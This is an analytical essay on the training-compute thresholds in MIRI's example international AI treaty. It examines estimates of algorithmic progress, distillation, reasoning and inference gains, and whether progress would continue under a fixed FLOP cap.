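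Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it can be built safely. Their treaty would limit new training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, further training of existing models to 10²³ and runs without approval to 10²². The team explains these limits in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

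The proposal's goal is for the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. A limit set too low would waste a great deal of value, and one set too high would be very dangerous. The team writes that "nobody knows" how high is too high.

Scaling laws aren't enough to determine how much training computation would produce a dangerous ability, such as automating AI research. They predict how accurately a model will guess the next piece of text, and someone would still have to link that accuracy to the ability. They also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, but both are improving quickly.

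The team therefore used existing models as reference points. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and the team did not think even the more advanced frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. It still set the ban below all of them, because frontier models seemed close to some dangerous abilities and the team expected algorithms to improve during the one or two years before a treaty could take effect. The team compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

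The margin for better algorithms is small, and all of it could be gone by the treaty's starting date. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites from earlier research, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. At the 16- to 60-fold yearly rate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, it would take four to six months.

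Scher and colleagues chose the two lower limits for more practical reasons. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. Governments can't recall the published copies, so the proposal would let people keep using them but limit further training to 10²³ FLOP. The lowest limit is 10²² FLOP because models trained with about that much computation had so far appeared harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to reach that level by accident.

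Ease of enforcement had little influence on these choices. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips, which costs only about a million dollars. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as the treaty's limit of 16 H100s.

The FLOP limits also depend on the treaty's restrictions on research. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors check the training code against it. MIRI describes two gambles. The first is that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins. Nobody inspects the code of smaller runs, so the second is that 10²² FLOP is too little even with whatever people discover illegally afterwards. If the research restrictions fail, both limits become weaker each year even though the numbers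 stay the same.

Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it. Either country could therefore block a permanent reduction, even one that only offset improvements in algorithms.

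They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical caps. The comparison supports using a number, since numbers leave less room for dispute than qualitative wording. But a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows a better model every year, while a 150-kiloton limit still allows the same explosive energy as in 1974.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

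Some of the biggest recent gains have come from training done after pre-training. Epoch AI estimated the size of the reinforcement learning stage for three reasoning models. The last column compares it with the treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training.

| Model | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Share of pre-training | Multiple of the treaty's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ | about 20 percent | 6 |
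| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 1.5 × 10²³ | under 1 percent | 1.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | under 0.01 percent | 0.0004 |

Nemotron scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1 on benchmarks with a quarter of the reinforcement learning. One likely reason is distillation: before reinforcement learning, Nvidia trained the model on examples of good reasoning, many of them written by DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft similarly used text from OpenAI's o3-mini to train Phi-4-reasoning, which also scored impressively for its size. The figures in the table exclude this earlier training and the computation that went into the models that wrote the examples.

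These cases show that two models with similar scores can differ greatly in the computation used for a given stage of training. The treaty would have stopped DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, which was well over its limit on further training, while the corresponding stage of Phi-4-reasoning falls far below even the level for monitoring. The cases don't show how much of each model's ability came from its teacher, because the base models differed too. Nemotron's took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train, more than ten times as much as DeepSeek's.

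How much capability does reasoning training add? Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts the gain into pre-training computation. The researchers took a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted a curve relating pre-training FLOP to benchmark scores. They then read off how much pre-training an ordinary model would have needed to match the score of its reasoning counterpart:

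compute-equivalent gain = pre-training FLOP needed to match the reasoning model ÷ FLOP used for the ordinary model

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, o1's gain over the earlier GPT-4o was about 9. Across several pairs of models and three science and mathematics benchmarks, estimates of the gain ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20 percent more training computation than the ordinary ones.

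A tenfold gain is large for a quota. It equals about two years of algorithmic progress at a threefold yearly rate, and it would let a run at a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP perform on these tests like an older kind of model trained with 10²⁵. The estimate is uncertain because the researchers had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model lay behind each reasoning model. They also did not separate out other improvements in algorithms, which could have made the estimate too low. The tests favour problems whose answers a computer can check, where reinforcement learning works best. About a tenth of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

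### More computing at the time of use

Part of this gain comes from letting the finished model think for longer, which adds nothing to its training total. Epoch AI separated the effect of longer thinking from that of reasoning training for one pair of Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It assumed that the second was the first with added reasoning training, and users can switch the second model's extended thinking on or off. The two effects contributed about equally. Because they multiply, a tenfold gain would be roughly a threefold gain from each.

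With the extra thinking, the newer model produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which takes much more compute. The developer needs that compute for every answer, whereas it trains the model only once. A training ceiling does not limit the compute used for answers, so a developer with many chips can get more from a capped model than a developer with few.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds no obligation tied to inference in the EU, US or UK threshold regimes. It concludes that training thresholds remain useful for screening models but are not enough by themselves. The treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar gap, because its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompting.

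Other improvements at the time of use need little computing. Hooker's examples are connecting a model to a search system and letting it read whole books at once, which can make it much better at specialised tasks with few or no extra training FLOP. These gains have no common measure, so a drafter cannot simply add them to the tenfold estimate.

### Hooker's objection

Hooker sees such gains as part of a larger problem, which is that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score for a model with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. Researchers have also been poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶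 FLOP over any other value.

The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares only parameters. By the formula above, training FLOP also depends on the amount of training text, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much computation as a large one trained on little. Some of the improvement may have come from longer training, which a FLOP ceiling counts. Hooker's evidence on prediction is stronger, and MIRI admits the same about its own thresholds.

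The US set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Hooker reports that one model exceeded it sixfold but did not appear clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. General-purpose models with some biological ability were subject to the higher general threshold because biological data made up less of their training.

### From a filter to a hard cap

Heim and Koessler agree that training computation is a crude measure of risk. It correlates with a model's accuracy, accuracy with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. In reply to Hooker, they argue that a threshold can still work well for the limited job of picking out the few models that deserve attention. Evaluations then determine what precautions each one needs.

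Part of this defence rests on the practical advantages of training computation, which matter just as much for a cap, because a ban has to apply before training and rival governments have to be able to verify it. The rest of the defence does not apply to a cap. Heim and Koessler hold that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final its consequences should be. They accept precautions based on computation alone if the developer can drop them once a model proves safe. A ban on training is burdensome, and a developer cannot show that a model is safe without being allowed to train it.

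The European Commission describes several hypothetical models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can do only one kind of task, such as forecasting the weather, playing chess or sharpening images. The EU can assess these models case by case. A treaty with a hard cap at that level would have to prohibit any that slightly exceeded it, unless it made exceptions. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions, for example for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but someone must then judge which projects are safe, which makes the cap somewhat less simple.

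Errors in the other direction, where a dangerous model falls below a legal threshold, are harder to correct. The EU can still designate such a model as a systemic risk. The treaty has a partial equivalent between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where inspectors can pause a run that shows worrying abilities. In this range the treaty uses computation as a filter, much as Heim and Koessler recommend, and their arguments support this use well.

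The case for the ban at 10²⁴ has to rest on precaution instead. MIRI's team believes that superintelligence could cause human extinction, so it would rather forbid many models wrongly than permit one wrongly. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has little reason to accept such a crude limit. Better FLOP accounting would reduce the number of errors, but it would not settle this disagreement.

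Even on MIRI's view, a cap must be set well below the level of training compute its drafters consider dangerous. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could leave a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements made after pre-training, and early reasoning models alone used up roughly that much on some tests.

A cap also cannot follow the industry, which is the remedy both sides consider for outdated thresholds. Hooker proposes examining the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked by several measures of risk. The study that Heim co-wrote for the Joint Research Centre would set a threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Both methods target the current leaders, so the threshold rises as they advance, whereas a quota meant to hold capability steady has to fall.

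## How fast algorithmic progress lowers the computation a capability needs

Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the training computation needed for a given capability shrinks each year. It includes gains from better algorithms, data and training methods. The faster it is, the faster a ceiling on training FLOP has to fall, and it also weakens quotas on chips, power and spending. Published estimates range from about 3 to 60 times a year. The table applies this range to a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today.

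| Algorithmic progress per year | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 20× | 5 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²² |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

After two years at the lowest rate of progress, training a model with the capability still takes slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold above which the treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training. At the highest rate, it takes less than 10²² FLOP, and the treaty requires no monitoring of training runs that small.

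Researchers estimate the rate in two main ways. Both require data on how much computation it took to train each existing model, how capable the model is and when it came out. Companies often keep the computation secret, and most capability tests become too easy within a year or two, so every estimate is based on little data.

### Fitting an equation to many models

One way to estimate algorithmic progress is to fit an equation to data on many models, relating performance to computation and date. Any improvement that growth in computation does not explain is counted as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after counting labour and capital. If researchers omit some computation, such as that used to write synthetic training text, the improvement it produces is also counted as algorithmic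 progress.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied only the pre-training of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (as restated in Tadepalli, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. A later calculation with updated data kept the central estimate but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64. The halving time for image classifiers was similar, at about 9 months.

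The 2024 study measured performance by how well a model predicts the next word in a fixed set of texts. This measure barely registers some of the things developers have worked on since, such as reasoning. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) instead. Early models fail the hard benchmarks completely and recent ones get nearly everything right on the easy ones, so the researchers first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale:

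score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The researchers then related capability to training computation F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more computation with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within one family, because such models share their algorithms and data. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, which gave an average k of 0.168. They could then calculate b for each record-setting model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a constant capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

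e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Small errors in k change the estimated rate a lot because k divides the exponent. The LLaMA 2 family's k of 0.20 gives a rate of 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20×. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value but saw no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried several other methods on the same data.

| Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
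| k from three families, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| k from three families, models with the best methods (highest b) | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Distilled models and a fourth family added | 5 | 2 to 40 |
| k from all models at once, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression on computation and date together | 20 | 7 to 40 |

The estimate of 2.7 is probably too low. Newer models tend to use both more computation and better methods, so fitting k to all models at once counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from computation. The same correlation makes it hard to separate the two effects with the regression in the last row.

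### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

In the other approach, researchers pick a score, find the first model to reach it, and then note each later model that reaches it with less computation than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the rate of progress, without an equation linking computation to capability. In this invented example, four models reach the chosen score.

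| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Cheapest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 8 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| B | July 2024 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | no |
| C | January 2025 | 10²⁴ | yes |
| D | July 2025 | 4 × 10²³ | yes |

Excluding Model B, the base-10 logarithms of the models' computation are 24.90, 24.00 and 23.60, at 0, 1 and 1.5 years. The best-fitting line falls by 0.87 a year, so the computation needed shrinks by a factor of about 7.5 (10^0.87) each year.

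Suppose instead that A's developer had poor methods and made up for them with five times as much computation, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Model B then counts as an improvement on A, and the line through all four models gives 26× a year, although the methods behind B, C and D haven't changed. Real data can give far more extreme estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. A line through those two models alone would imply a yearly factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

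Aaron Scher used this approach in the MIRI analysis that produced the range of 16 to 60. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher drew a line for every fifth point on the index, and twelve had enough models to give a slope. The slopes ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. The mean, weighted by how much Scher trusted each line, was 57×, which Scher rounded to 60× in the title.

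Much of the difference between the two averages comes from the line at 45 points, which gives the 30,000×. Without it, the weighted mean would be about 25×, so the median summarizes these data better.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher and took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The training computation fell 11-fold, a rate of about 47× a year, though a single pair chosen for its efficiency can't establish a trend.

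Ho and colleagues also drew such lines and got a median of 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×. They trust this method less than their equation because each line has few models. Scher replies that their main estimate depends on k, which they calculated from only twelve models, fewer than the lines use. Both criticisms are fair, and neither method can narrow the rate to within a factor of two.

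### Inferring the rate from prices

Developers often keep training computation secret, but they publish what they charge for using a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks on various models between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models that offered the best performance at their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

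Lower profit margins and cheaper hardware explain part of that fall. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition keeps prices close to costs. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the cost for these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by the yearly hardware improvement of 1.43× leaves 3.2× a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. A mathematics benchmark gave almost the same result. Epoch AI has since published a faster hardware trend of 1.49× a year, which would lower the science figure to 3.1×.

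Tadepalli notes that this agrees with the 2024 estimate for training. But a price reflects the computation needed to use a model, and developers can reduce that by spending more computation on training. For example, they can train a small model on far more text than is efficient, or train it on a large model's outputs. Tadepalli cites a trade-off in which cutting inference computation by a factor of 10 takes 10 to 100 times more training computation. A developer at a FLOP ceiling could not freely add that training computation, so the agreement between the two figures is weak evidence about how fast such a ceiling would erode.

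In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen 13-fold a year. They did not adjust for hardware or profit margins, so 13× overstates algorithmic progress. The price falls faster for newer capabilities, at 75× a year when a model has just reached a score and 4.7× a year two years later. This may be because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

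The cost of matching GPT-2, a much older model, has fallen even more slowly. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train it in 2019. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy matched its results on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold, or 2.5× a year, and cheaper hardware accounts for some of that.

### The main estimates side by side

In February 2026 Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. The estimate is meant to cover all training, including post-training. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but doubts that several different methods would all point to rapid progress by coincidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training computation as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a test of general knowledge. This simple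 comparison implies a rate of 2× to 5× a year.

The review also lists a statistical estimate by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated about 6.3× in another survey of the evidence, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*.

| Estimate | Data | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012 to 2023, pre-training | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95 percent) |
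| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | mostly pre-training | 3 | 2 to 40 (95 percent) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | prices of open-weight models, 2024 to 2025 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90 percent) |
| Ho and colleagues | record-setting models, benchmark scores | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| MIRI | cheapest models at each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16 (median) | 2 to 30,000 (across scores) |
| Ho's review | judgement, all training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80 percent) |

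Research from the second half of 2026 mostly reuses these figures. Tadepalli pools estimates between 2.5× and 3.2×. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites the full range from 3× to 60×.

### Catching up and leading

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher separates catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the computation needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods improve the most capable models, for a given growth in computation.

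Followers have an advantage because they know that the capability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's output. Each line in the MIRI analysis starts with the first model to reach a given score, so it measures catch-up directly.

Frontier progress is harder to observe because it depends on how much computation last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model, and nobody trains a model with the old methods to find out. Companies can estimate this from their own scaling curves. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A new model takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, so the methods have improved about threefold. Davidson has heard rumours of gains of 10× a year at AI companies and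 guesses that the figure comes from this kind of calculation. Outsiders don't have the scaling curves, so they have to use statistical methods like those above.

The frontier rate can exceed the catch-up rate. If extra computation brings only small gains at the frontier, matching a new model with old methods would take an enormous training run, so the measured frontier rate would be high.

### Inefficient starting points

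One critic argued that the MIRI result depended on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many researchers believe these models used relatively inefficient methods and reached their scores through very large amounts of computation. As in the example with model A, a wasteful first model makes its successors look more efficient than they are. The critic suggested separate rates for catching up with such models and for catching up with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

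When Scher repeated the analysis without the Llama and Grok models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought it mattered that removing so few models had moved the mean so much. The critic also thought a method whose results ranged from 2× to 30,000× was unreliable. Scher agreed that the exact number deserved little confidence, but pointed out that most of the slopes were well above the 3× that people had been assuming. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

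Scher and the critic ended up with similar predictions. A model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP had reached a certain score in September 2025. Scher predicted that the computation needed to reach that score would fall 20-fold over the following year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. The critic expected the true rate of catch-up to be somewhat lower than such figures, because they include the effects of benchmark tuning and extra inference.

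Missing data can cause the same problem as wasteful models. GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, because weaker models from before 2023 lack either a score or a computation estimate. GPT-3.5, for example, scores about 8 points but has no computation estimate. The line for 5 points therefore starts with a training run far larger than that score needed, which makes the slope too steep.

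### Gains after pre-training

Some of the gap between 3× and the higher figures exists because the 2024 study leaves out improvements made after pre-training, while the benchmark studies include them at least in part. Anthropic has informally estimated that these later improvements alone contribute 3× a year, without explaining how it reached that figure. If pre-training methods improve at the same rate, the combined rate is 9× a year, close to Ho's best guess.

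The gains are easier to count than the computation used to achieve them. Scher's computation figures generally cover only pre-training. Scher thinks that later stages added less than 10 percent to the computation for the great majority of the models, which would hardly change the results, but some recent models, such as Grok 4, used much more in those stages.

Reasoning models also use more computation per answer. The MIRI analysis uses their scores at the highest setting, so it compares models that reason at length with older ones that answer immediately. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. Scher considers this a minor problem for assessing dangerous uses, because inference is usually cheap compared with what an attacker can afford. In one experiment, language models produced working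 cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that the cost matters on harder tasks, where models are only just becoming useful.

A ceiling on training FLOP does not limit inference, so the higher rates apply to it. They overstate how fast a quota in chips or power erodes, because that quota also limits inference.

### Better data and stronger teachers

Changes in model design alone do not seem large enough to explain a rate of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 use broadly similar networks, but they came out almost six years apart, so at that rate their methods would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho thinks that much of the improvement comes from data, as the researcher Beren Millidge argued earlier.

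GPT-2 learned from lightly edited web pages. Developers now filter their text heavily, adjust the mix of subjects, and generate or buy material aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend a great deal on this data; Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Benchmark scores reflect the benefit of better data, but a study that scores models on predicting a fixed set of ordinary texts will miss most of it.

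Distillation can produce especially large gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training computation. The saving looks this large only because the 3 percent excludes the computation used to train the teacher.

Data may not explain all of the progress. Ho and colleagues excluded the models they knew to be distilled and still found progress of 6× a year, though some distilled models may remain because developers often don't disclose whether they used a teacher model. Scher thinks excluding distilled models is a mistake when measuring catch-up, since followers will use whatever models exist. Ho and colleagues excluded them to study how a model's capability depends on its own training run.

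The source of the gain matters for a quota because it affects who can benefit. Anyone who obtains a good dataset can use it without knowing how it was made. A government that restricts research on algorithms but lets companies keep improving their data would leave a large part of algorithmic progress unrestricted.

### Unequal laboratories

The 2024 study's equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill objected that this is false and could make the estimate much too high or too low. Ho accepts that the objection is potentially devastating and says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

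The direction of the error depends on which laboratories use the most computation. If those with the best methods also train the largest models, the equation attributes some of the gains from their methods to computation, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If laboratories with weaker methods compensate with larger runs, computation looks less useful than it is, and the estimate is too high. Comparing models within one family, as Ho and colleagues did for k, avoids much of this problem but leaves very few models to compare.

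### Tuning models to the tests

Developers may also train models to score highly on well-known benchmarks without making them equally good at real work. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks for which leading laboratories had published results with other benchmarks. Models appeared more capable on the first group by 0.12 units, or about a fifth of what the best models gain in a year. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

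That result is reassuring about models in general but less so about those trained with the least computation, which determine the slopes in the MIRI analysis. Small distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*. Picking the smallest training run that reaches each score tends to select models that benefit from this, along with any whose computation has been underestimated. Scher found and corrected several such underestimates, which had pushed the result in an early version of the analysis to 200×.

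### Signs of faster progress since 2024

Most of these estimates use data from before 2026, and progress at the frontier may have sped up. The best score on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so larger runs alone do not explain the difference. Longer reasoning during use may explain part of it.

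*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models and employs Cotra. Cotra concludes that Anthropic's AI systems have probably already doubled the company's pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

The equation from the *Rosetta Stone* study gives a rough estimate of what would happen if capability grew twice as fast. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, of which fivefold growth in computation supplied 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27. If the total rose to 1.1 with the same growth in computation, better methods would have to supply the other 0.83, and the computation a given capability needs would fall by a factor of e^(0.83 ÷ 0.168), or about 140, each year. That number is too sensitive to k to take literally, but even a modest acceleration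 in capability can imply that a quota erodes much faster.

### The rate that fits a quota's purpose

A cap meant to keep everyone below a fixed capability has to be lowered as fast as catch-up progress reduces the computation that capability needs. The cap fails as soon as one developer reaches the capability within the limit, so the most compute-efficient known method matters more than the average one. The cap also has to account for hidden training. *The Closing Window* warns that falling requirements will eventually bring dangerous models within reach of small, unmonitored clusters, and that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough. For setting such a cap, Scher's 20× is a better planning figure than the 3× from 2024, though its interval runs from 2× to 200×.

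A cap meant to slow the leading developers depends on frontier progress. Nobody has yet built the models it is supposed to delay, so developers have no stronger model to copy. Ho and colleagues' 6× is the published estimate that best fits this purpose, because it is based on record-setting models and excludes known distillation. It may be too low if progress has sped up since 2025.

Some quotas need both the catch-up rate and the frontier rate. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap new runs at 10²⁴ FLOP in a world that already has much larger models. Distillation can bring a small model closer to its teacher, but it does not by itself take anyone beyond the best existing model. Suppose the best existing model took 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap. At a catch-up rate of 20× a year, developers under the cap would match it after about 18 months. They would then have no better teacher,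 and further gains would come at the frontier rate.

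## Whether algorithmic progress would stay as fast under a cap

The rates in the previous section come from years when the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. A binding cap would end that growth, and algorithmic progress could then slow for two reasons. Some methods save a larger share of the computation in bigger runs, so part of the measured progress came from the growth of the runs. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, and a cap may leave them with less.

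### Methods that save more in larger runs

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from published models that a developer in 2023 needed about 22,000 times fewer operations than in 2012 to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the innovations behind this gain.

They began with ablation experiments, in which they removed an innovation from a model, retrained it, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss (its error in predicting the next token). The test model had only 3.6 million parameters. A newer optimizer, the rule that adjusts parameters during training, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Different schedules for the size of the adjustments changed the result by less than 5 percent.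 The savings also overlapped, so undoing four changes together increased the computation needed by a factor of only 1.33, rather than the 3.55 expected if their effects multiplied.

Together, the innovations tested explain less than a tenfold gain at this scale. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small to account for the full gain.

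Much of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as runs grow. Before 2017, leading language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process text one token at a time. Transformers, which process many tokens in parallel, then replaced them. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that in their first results, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The revised figures are 7.9 and 29.

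Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute budget used for 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which corrected how developers divide computation between a larger model and more text.

The extrapolation is fragile. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Epoch AI criticizes the first version for projecting across five orders of magnitude to get 2.23× a year at 10²³ FLOP. A later version by Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. Even with the curves fixed to the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, changing the gap between their slopes by 25 percent puts the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or about 1.75× to 2.6× a year.

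The general finding is better supported than the totals. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixtures of experts also grows with compute. The estimates are 7× at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2×.

### What happens when runs stop growing

The fitted curves show how growth in run size can look like algorithmic progress. As computation C rises, the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^−0.089 for a Transformer of the 2017 type and C^−0.067 for an LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to C^(0.089 ÷ 0.067), or C^1.33. Dividing by C gives:

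Transformer's advantage ∝ C^0.33

If training runs grow fivefold a year, the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows by a factor of 5^0.33, or 1.7, a year. A developer who switched to Transformers in 2017 and changed nothing afterwards would still appear to improve by 1.7× a year compared with LSTMs. Under a fixed ceiling, this apparent improvement would stop. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which one series of models improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

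Developers under a cap would still get whatever benefit a method brings at the permitted size. If someone invented a design that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, developers at the cap would immediately get its full benefit for runs of that size. Further progress would then require another discovery. The table shows what the study's results imply for runs of a fixed size.

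| Fixed run size (FLOP) | Period | Total gain | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2012 to 2023 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2012 to 2023 | 155 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 2012 to 2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| 1.3 × 10²², after the switch to Transformers | 2017 to 2023 | 9.6 | 1.5 |

The second row uses figures from an earlier version of the study. Forethought spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025, which gives 1.9× a year, or a doubling time of about 13 months, compared with 7 months when training runs grow as they did historically. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, spreads it over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58× a year. The longer period fits better because the LSTM design used in the experiments was available in 2012.

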